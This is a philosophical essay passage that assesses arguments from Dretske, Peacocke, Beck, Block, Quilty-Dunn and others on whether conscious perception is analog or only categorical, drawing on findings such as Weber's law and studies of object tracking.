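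Ahissar and colleagues would presumably answer that the person can report it, even if only to herself. Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested whether signs of awareness depend on reporting by comparing trials on which people reported what they saw with trials on which they didn't. An electrical signal at about 250 to 300 milliseconds tracked awareness in both conditions. The late P3b response, which many researchers had taken as a sign of consciousness, appeared only when people had to report. Earlier signals grew with the strength of the stimulus. Ahissar and colleagues can still say that people were *able* to report on the other trials, or did so silently. But if silent reports lack the late activity that accompanies open ones, it is harder to treat perceiving and reporting as a single process.

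## Philosophical arguments that perception is analog

Brain recordings can show that activity varies with a continuous value, but they can't easily show whether the person experiences that value. Philosophers who think that perception is analog mostly start from other facts, such as how finely people can tell stimuli apart and what they can think but cannot see. Many of their arguments cover both conscious and unconscious perception, and several are about concepts rather than categories. Most of these arguments therefore need an extra premise to count against the thesis of Ahissar and colleagues.

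### More shades than concepts

In 1982, the philosopher Gareth Evans questioned whether people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. Christopher Peacocke and others turned this doubt into the argument from fineness of grain:

1. People see far more shades than they have concepts for.
2. If seeing a shade required a concept of it, they couldn't see a shade for which they had no concept.
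3. So seeing a shade doesn't require a concept of it.

The argument counts against the category-only claim if people are conscious of these shades and if perceptual categories are about as coarse as concepts. A defender of the claim could deny the second condition by saying that perception has many narrow categories that thought never uses. But then, as with pitch, there would be nearly as many categories as detectable differences. The argument doesn't count against the added-category claim, since someone who sees an exact shade may also see it as green.

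John McDowell replied in 1994 that a person looking at a shade can form a concept of it on the spot by thinking "that shade". These demonstrative concepts would then be as numerous as the shades themselves. McDowell thought that the concept must outlast the experience, if only briefly. But someone who has picked a white from a paint card may be unable to say, a minute later, whether it was that white or the one next to it, although she could see the difference when they were side by side. She also seems to need to see the shade before she can think of it as "that shade", in which case the concept can't be what lets her see it.

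Berger and Rosenthal suggest comparative concepts instead. People have no separate concept for each shade of red, but they have concepts of brightness and of closeness to neighbouring colours and to the colours of familiar things. They can combine these to pick out a shade as, say, a little darker than a ripe tomato and slightly nearer to orange. This seems right as an account of thought, but it doesn't help the category-only claim much. With only ten steps each for hue, saturation and brightness, a person could distinguish a thousand colours, and the steps would be in the same order as the colours they represented.

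Kozak (2021), in *The Analog-Digital Distinction Fails to Explain the Perception-Thought Distinction*, doubts that fine grain is unique to perception. He points out that a picture may be too coarse to show a difference between aqua and cyan that the two words capture. Web designers use both names for the same colour, but his general point holds, because "589.3 nanometres" specifies the light of a yellow lamp more precisely than a glance can. Fine grain therefore does not prove that a format is analog. But the category-only claim is about how coarse conscious percepts are, so evidence of fine grain counts against it whatever their format.

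A better objection to the first premise is that discrimination may mislead us about how precise each percept is. Block raises this possibility in the section *Just noticeable differences* of a 2015 paper. People with absolute pitch, who can name a note without hearing another for comparison, can identify perhaps 100 pitches but discriminate many thousands. Each pitch may seem to have its own character only because we notice the difference when we hear two of them. Similarly, a person might see the edge between two adjoining greys without seeing either as an exact grey. If Block's suspicion is correct, people see fewer distinct shades than discrimination tests imply. They would still be conscious of a difference between two things of the same category, which is enough to refute the category-only claim.

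### Dretske's speedometer

Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, uses "analog" and "digital" for two ways of carrying a fact. A signal carries a fact in digital form if it carries no more specific information about the thing in question, and in analog form if it does. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that fact in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries it in analog form, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is, how dark it is and what shape the cup has. Similarly, a picture of a yellow ball between a red one and a blue one has to show whether the red or the blue ball is on the left, which a sentence can leave out.

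Dretske imagines a device that tells learner drivers when to change gear. A speedometer registers any of 100 speeds, from 0 to 99 mph, and a converter turns the reading into one of four tones, for 0–14, 15–24, 25–49 and 50–99 mph. If all speeds are equally likely, the speedometer carries about 6.6 bits of information, while the tones carry about 1.7 bits on average. The driver hears the same tone at 32 mph as at 43, and this loss of detail is what makes the tones a classification. The argument about perception is similar:

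1. To classify things is to treat different things as the same, so a system that classifies must discard information.
2. Sensory experience contains the detail that classification discards.
3. So experience comes before classification, which belongs to thought.

Ahissar and colleagues also describe a chain in which a rich signal loses detail and becomes a category, but they place conscious perception after the loss of detail, where Dretske places it before. They therefore disagree with his second premise, which he supports partly with the brief sensory store that Sperling's letter experiments revealed.

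He also describes a short-sighted teacher who is teaching a child with keen eyesight to recognise daffodils. The child may take in more detail from the flowers than the teacher does, but only the teacher knows that they are daffodils. To learn what they are, the child needs to code the information she already receives in a different way, rather than receive more of it.

Dretske's definition of analog doesn't require continuity. The speedometer has only 100 readings and still counts as analog relative to the tones, so a defender of the category-only claim can't answer the argument by pointing out that perception has limited resolution. If the child consciously sees details that none of her categories capture, the claim is false.

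The argument is weaker against the added-category claim. It shows that a classification leaves out detail, but experience could still contain both the detail and the category, just as a driver can look at the dial while the tone sounds. The child may also see the daffodil as a flower, though Dretske adds that she may not know even that it is a flower. He keeps categories out of experience mainly by counting all classification as cognitive. If the colour groups in babies or the faces that pop out of a display reflect categories in vision, some classification happens earlier than he allows.

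### Consciousness between edges and categories

The linguist Ray Jackendoff proposed in 1987 that consciousness belongs to the middle of the chain, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz later developed the idea. They drew on David Marr's theory of vision, which has three main levels. At the lowest, the brain registers edges and patches of light. At the intermediate level, it joins these into surfaces and shapes, as they appear from where the viewer is standing. At the highest, it represents objects independently of the viewpoint, which lets a person recognise a chair from any side. The argument runs as follows:

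1. People consciously see whole shapes and surfaces from a point of view.
2. The lowest level has no whole shapes, and the highest has no point of view.
3. So conscious vision corresponds to the intermediate level.

As you walk around a chair, the way it looks keeps changing, although it remains a chair. If you were conscious only of the category, nothing would seem to change. This counts heavily against the category-only claim. The view that perception is analog also fits the Cogitate consortium's finding that the direction of a face was easy to decode at the back of the brain but not in the prefrontal cortex.

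If Prinz is right, the added-category claim is false too, at least for kinds of object. Block lists him among those who think that people never consciously perceive high-level properties such as being a face. On their view, when something looks like a face, a person perceives its colours and shapes and judges that it is a face. Block thinks that people do perceive some high-level properties, and cites as evidence visual agnosia, an inability to recognise things by sight. In the associative form, people group the parts of an object normally or almost normally but cannot recognise it.

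Agnosia supports Block only if something is missing from how things look to people with the condition, not just from what they can judge. It also creates a problem for the added-category claim. Some people with associative agnosia can copy a drawing accurately without knowing what it shows. They must see the lines well enough to reproduce them, so they seem to have a conscious percept that doesn't represent what kind of object is drawn. A defender of the claim would have to appeal to categories of shape instead, such as "round" or "straight".

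But the intermediate level isn't always free of categories. For language, Jackendoff thought that people are aware of phonological structure, the pattern of speech sounds that lies between the sound waves and the meaning. Phonemes are the standard example of perceptual categories, so Jackendoff's view of hearing /d/ and /t/ is fairly close to that of Ahissar and colleagues, though his view of seeing chairs is not.

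### Weber's law and noisy magnitudes

Jacob Beck's main argument, which he set out in *Perception Is Analog* (2019), begins with a regularity that psychologists have known since the nineteenth century. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference people can detect is a constant fraction of the value they start from:

ΔI = k × I

Here I is the starting value, ΔI is the smallest detectable difference and k is a constant for that kind of stimulus. If k is 2 per cent for weight, people can just tell 100 g from 102 g. At 1,000 g they need a difference of 20 g, and 2 g more makes almost no difference to them. Beck notes that the same sensitivity to ratios appears for length, duration, brightness, loudness, the concentration of sugar or salt, and numbers above three. He argues roughly as follows:

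1. For many magnitudes, how easily people tell two values apart depends on the ratio between them.
2. This is what we should expect if the brain represents each magnitude by a noisy magnitude of its own, such as a firing rate, that rises and falls with it.
3. A code made of separate symbols would produce the pattern only with special assumptions.
4. So the brain probably represents these magnitudes by internal magnitudes.

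In *Structural and Analog Representation*, Maley uses thermometers to illustrate the difference between analog and digital codes. A column of liquid 74 cm high is taller than one of 73 cm, whereas the digits "74" are only a different string from "73". Noise therefore affects the codes differently. In binary, 40 is 101000, 39 is 100111 and 32 is 100000. If each digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping, 40 turns into 32 about once in a hundred times, but into 39 only about once in a hundred million. A person with such a code would confuse 40 with 32 far more often than with 39.

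The analog explanation also needs an assumption about noise, as Beck says in a footnote. Suppose that an internal magnitude rises in proportion to weight, and that people choose whichever of two weights has the higher internal value. The table shows how often they would be right if the noise had a standard deviation of 2 per cent of the weight, and how often they would be right if the standard deviation were equivalent to 2 g at every weight.

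| Weights compared | Noise is 2% of the weight | Noise is always 2 g |
|---|---|---|
| 100 g and 102 g | 76% | 76% |
| 1,000 g and 1,002 g | 53% | 76% |
| 1,000 g and 1,020 g | 76% | Almost 100% |

Only the middle column follows Weber's law. Constant noise would also produce Weber's law if the internal magnitude rose with the logarithm of the weight, because 100 and 102 are as far apart on a logarithmic scale as 1,000 and 1,020.

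Beck accepts that someone could design a digital code, with suitable noise, that obeyed Weber's law, but he thinks this would be ad hoc. That seems a little unfair, because computers routinely store numbers to a fixed number of significant figures, and their rounding errors therefore grow roughly in proportion to the numbers. Scales that kept three significant figures would show both 102.1 g and 102.4 g as 102 g, and both 1,021 g and 1,024 g as 1,020 g. The match with Weber's law is only approximate, since the steps would suddenly grow from 1 g to 10 g at 1,000 g. A binary version would have smaller jumps, which experimenters might find hard to detect.

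A different discrete code would match Weber's law more closely. Suppose the brain had separate levels for weight, each standing for a value 1 per cent above the last, and noise moved a representation up or down by a level or two. The brain would need only about 230 levels to cover 100 g to 1,000 g. But these levels would keep the order of the weights, like the positions of the stepping clock, so the code would still be analog in the sense that matters to Beck. Weber's law is therefore better evidence that perception preserves order and spacing than that it is continuous.

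The law may also have a source outside the brain. Pednekar, Krishnadas and colleagues (2023), in *Weber's Law of perception is a consequence of resolving the intensity*, trace it to how natural light and sound fluctuate. On their account, a system that resolves the intensity of such signals with the least possible error will follow the law. That would make the law weaker evidence about the brain's code for light and sound, though it isn't obvious how the explanation would extend to length or number.

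### Analog contents and conscious experience

In 2023, Beck distinguished the vehicle of a representation, the medium that carries it, from its content, how it represents the world as being. Weber's law is evidence about vehicles. To assess contents, he started with a test by Peacocke, who thinks a percept has digital content if people can recognise what it represents just by looking. People can see that there are three strokes on a page, but they have to count to find out whether there are 28 or 29.

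Beck objects that recognition is a matter of degree. Seven strokes are a little harder to recognise than six and a little easier than eight, so any dividing line would be arbitrary. He proposes looking instead at how recognition changes with magnitude. The content is analog if recognition worsens gradually, and digital if it stays the same, as it does from one to three strokes, or changes suddenly, as it does at a category boundary.

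Beck doesn't think that all perception has analog content. He counts colours and phonemes as digital because he thinks people discriminate much better between these categories than within them. But when researchers measured colour thresholds, they found this improvement at only a few borders between hues, and for speech sounds it disappeared when listeners had little to remember. By Beck's test, much of our perception of colour and speech would therefore have analog content.

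He suggests that a percept of seven strokes might have a range as its content, for example five to nine, and a percept of 27 strokes a wider range, perhaps 20 to 34. Such imprecise perception isn't categorical, even though a range, like a category, covers several values. A category has the same limits for all its members, whereas the range for 28 strokes would be slightly higher than the range for 27 and overlap heavily with it.

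Ahissar and colleagues could accept noisy magnitudes in the brain and still say that only categories become conscious. People can obey Weber's law without being aware of the differences they respond to. Justin Halberda and Darko Odic write that, in theory, even a baby would do better than chance at picking the larger of 10,001 and 10,000 dots, given enough trials. Beck's argument counts against the category-only claim only if the graded values also reach awareness. For large differences, it is hard to deny that they do. Someone who lifts two heavy suitcases can usually say which is heavier and whether it is slightly or much heavier.

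A related law bears on the report claim. The psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to give numbers in proportion to how strong a light or sound seemed. He found that the answers followed a power law:

perceived intensity = k × (physical intensity)^a

The exponent a varies with the kind of stimulus. For the brightness of a light it is often about a third, so the light has to be eight times as intense to look twice as bright. Block notes that the law also holds for other stimuli, such as warmth, pressure, vibration and electric shock. A spoken number is a verbal report, so these results are evidence that verbal reports can vary by degrees with a stimulus. The evidence would be stronger if it came from single answers, because averages can hide people's preference for round numbers.

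### Why nobody sees "red or green"

Block argues that perception is by its nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional. An iconic format is picture-like, and for Block this means roughly that changes in the representation mirror changes in the world. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking, by Ned Block*, Mandelbaum picks out what he considers Block's strongest argument:

1. If perception used the same concepts and sentence-like structures as thought, people should be able to perceive things in "or" and "not" terms.
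2. People can think that something is red or green, but they can't see it as red-or-green.
3. So perception doesn't use those concepts and structures.

Pictures have the same limitation. Kozak points out that a portrait of John with blond hair doesn't express the thought that his hair isn't red. That thought leaves open whether his hair is blond, black or green, and no picture can show all the possibilities at once. Block also mentions binocular rivalry, in which experimenters show a face to one eye and a house to the other. Viewers see the face and the house in turn, but never a face-or-house.

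Mandelbaum replies that facts about experience reveal little about the processing behind it. We don't see probabilities either, but he thinks vision uses them. He also suggests that vision might have its own language-like code, with separate symbols and subject-predicate structure but without "or" and "not". Berger and Rosenthal have another explanation, which is that concepts in perception are tied to sensory qualities, and these can represent red but not the absence of green.

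Mandelbaum's point about processing is a good defence of concepts in vision, but it is less useful for defending a thesis about conscious perception, because he agrees with Block that nobody consciously sees anything as red-or-green.

Block accepts that people perceive colour categories, so his argument is compatible with the added-category claim, but it suggests a difficulty for the category-only claim. "Green" covers lime, olive and emerald without specifying which, much as "red or green" leaves the colour open. If people were conscious only of the category, a leaf in good light should look green without looking any particular shade of green, even roughly. That seems about as hard to imagine as seeing something as red-or-green.

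It is also doubtful whether format marks the border between perception and thought. The main counterexample in Beck's *Between Perception and Thought* is a hummingbird that often flies more than half a kilometre in search of nectar. To arrive after a flower has refilled but before a competitor gets there, the bird has to combine the rate of refilling with the time since its last visit. Beck thinks it does this with analog magnitudes, even though the flower is out of sight and so the bird is not perceiving it.

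People seem to reason with analog magnitudes too. Judging whether 4 + 5 is closer to 8 or to 3 engages parietal areas, and damage there impairs approximate arithmetic but spares exact arithmetic. Damage to frontal language areas impairs exact arithmetic but spares approximate arithmetic. This evidence conflicts with Ehud Ahissar's remark that all thoughts are digital, unless he doesn't count estimates as thoughts.

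Kozak argues that the contrast between analog and digital is neither necessary nor sufficient to separate perception from thought. A machine can calculate by analog or digital means, and a picture can be digital. In an ordinary digital photograph, each pixel has one of about 17 million colours. A percept could also be made of separate values and still be far too detailed to fit the claim that conscious perception is always categorical.

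### Pictures and labels in the same percept

A thermometer with a line at 38°C is both analog and categorical, because the mercury rises continuously and the line separates fever from no fever. Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022), in *The Structure of Analog Representation*, argue that being analog comes in degrees, and extend their theory to systems that are partly analog and partly symbolic. On their account, a system is analog because of the rule that links its states to what they represent. They compare two identical-looking maps that use the same 100 shades of red for the same 100 population densities. In the first, a darker shade stands for a denser population. In the second, someone has assigned each shade to a density separately and happened to arrive at the same pairs, so only the first map is analog.

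A brain scan could therefore show activity rising with brightness without showing whether the brain uses that order. More importantly for the thesis of Ahissar and colleagues, even if part of a percept is analog, the rest of it could still include a category.

Quilty-Dunn, in *Perceptual Pluralism*, argues that perception produces both picture-like and language-like representations. In a picture of a checkered shirt, a single patch shows the shirt's colour, texture, shape and location, while a description can have a separate word for each.

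Quilty-Dunn cites experiments on averages as evidence for picture-like representations. Dan Ariely showed people up to 16 circles of different sizes and then a single test circle. They couldn't tell whether the test circle had been in the set, but they could judge better than chance whether it was larger or smaller than the set's average. Quilty-Dunn thinks the visual system averaged over a picture-like representation, without a separate label for each circle.

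The evidence for labels comes mainly from studies of how people keep track of objects. In a typical experiment, about eight identical shapes appear on a screen, four of them flash, and then all eight move around. People can follow the four even when they cross paths or pass behind barriers. They can also keep following an object while its colour or shape changes, often without noticing the change. If the visual system used a single picture-like representation, people who lost track of an object's colour should also lose track of the object. Quilty-Dunn infers that the visual system has a separate symbol for the object itself, which works a little like the word "this".

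Other experiments test what these symbols carry with them. Two letters appear briefly inside two shapes, the letters vanish and the shapes move. A letter then appears in one of the shapes, and people say whether it is one of the two they saw before. They answer faster if it returns in the same shape, even though the shape makes no difference to the right answer. Researchers have found the same advantage when the match is more abstract:

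| What appeared first | What appeared later in the same object |
|---|---|
| The word "bread" | The word "BREAD" |
| The word "apple" | A picture of an apple |
| A picture of a telephone | The sound of a telephone ringing |

The word "apple" doesn't look like an apple, so the symbol for the object must carry the category in some form that doesn't depend on appearance. Simple association doesn't seem to explain the effect, because seeing "doctor" made people faster to recognise "nurse", but they were no faster still when "nurse" appeared in the same object. In the experiment with sounds, people silently repeated words throughout, which should have kept them from naming the pictures to themselves.

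Block replies that these experiments test working memory, where thought may already have added labels to the percept. Quilty-Dunn answers with an experiment by Stephen Mitroff and colleagues, in which two objects moved towards each other and could be seen either as bouncing or as passing through each other. People said that they had passed through, but their response times matched the pattern for bouncing. Since the object symbols didn't match people's judgments, Quilty-Dunn concludes that vision produces them independently of thought.

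This is a good answer to Block, but it weakens the evidence that the symbols are conscious. If people had consciously perceived the objects as the symbols represented them, they should have reported bouncing. The experiments therefore support the view that vision attaches categories to objects, but they don't show that every conscious percept includes a category. A symbol that works like "this" also doesn't categorize its object. Still, a pluralist can accept the best evidence for analog perception and hold the added-category claim.

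### Qualities with and without concepts

Berger and Rosenthal divide perception differently. They hold that mental qualities alone are enough to perceive things like colours and shapes, but that seeing a dog as a dog, for example, also takes a concept. They define a mental quality as the property of a mental state that lets a person tell one stimulus from others. They arrange colours in a space by how easily people can tell them apart, with dimensions for hue, saturation and brightness, and give each mental quality the matching place in a second space. Neighbouring shades have neighbouring qualities, so the qualities preserve the structure of what they represent. Berger and Rosenthal don't describe the qualities as pictures, and complain that "iconic format" is little more than a label.

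The two elements also influence each other. A pile of laundry in a dark corner may still look like a horse to someone who knows there is no horse in the room. Berger and Rosenthal suggest that the mental qualities, which depend on the senses, not belief, keep prompting the concept of a horse. This helps them answer the objection that concepts in perception should change as readily as beliefs do.

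Berger and Rosenthal cite a 1986 study of colour constancy by Lawrence Arend and Adam Reeves as experimental support. People were faster and more accurate when they judged the colour of a piece of paper than when they judged the colour on its own. Berger and Rosenthal take this as a sign that seeing a colour as belonging to an object involves a concept, while seeing just the colour doesn't. The result fits their view, but the two questions may have led people to attend to different things, such as the surface of the paper in one case and the light reaching the eye in the other.

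Unlike Quilty-Dunn's pluralism, this account directly challenges the added-category claim. If mental qualities are enough for seeing red, a person can see red without categorising it. But Berger and Rosenthal add that people who see a red patch almost always conceptualise it as a red patch, except when they are half asleep, badly distracted or disoriented.

They disagree with Ahissar and colleagues mainly about the word "invariably", and the disagreement is hard to test. A woman who is just waking up might be aware of a red glow for a moment before she takes it as red, or as anything at all. If an experimenter asked her what she could see, the question would probably make her think of it as red.
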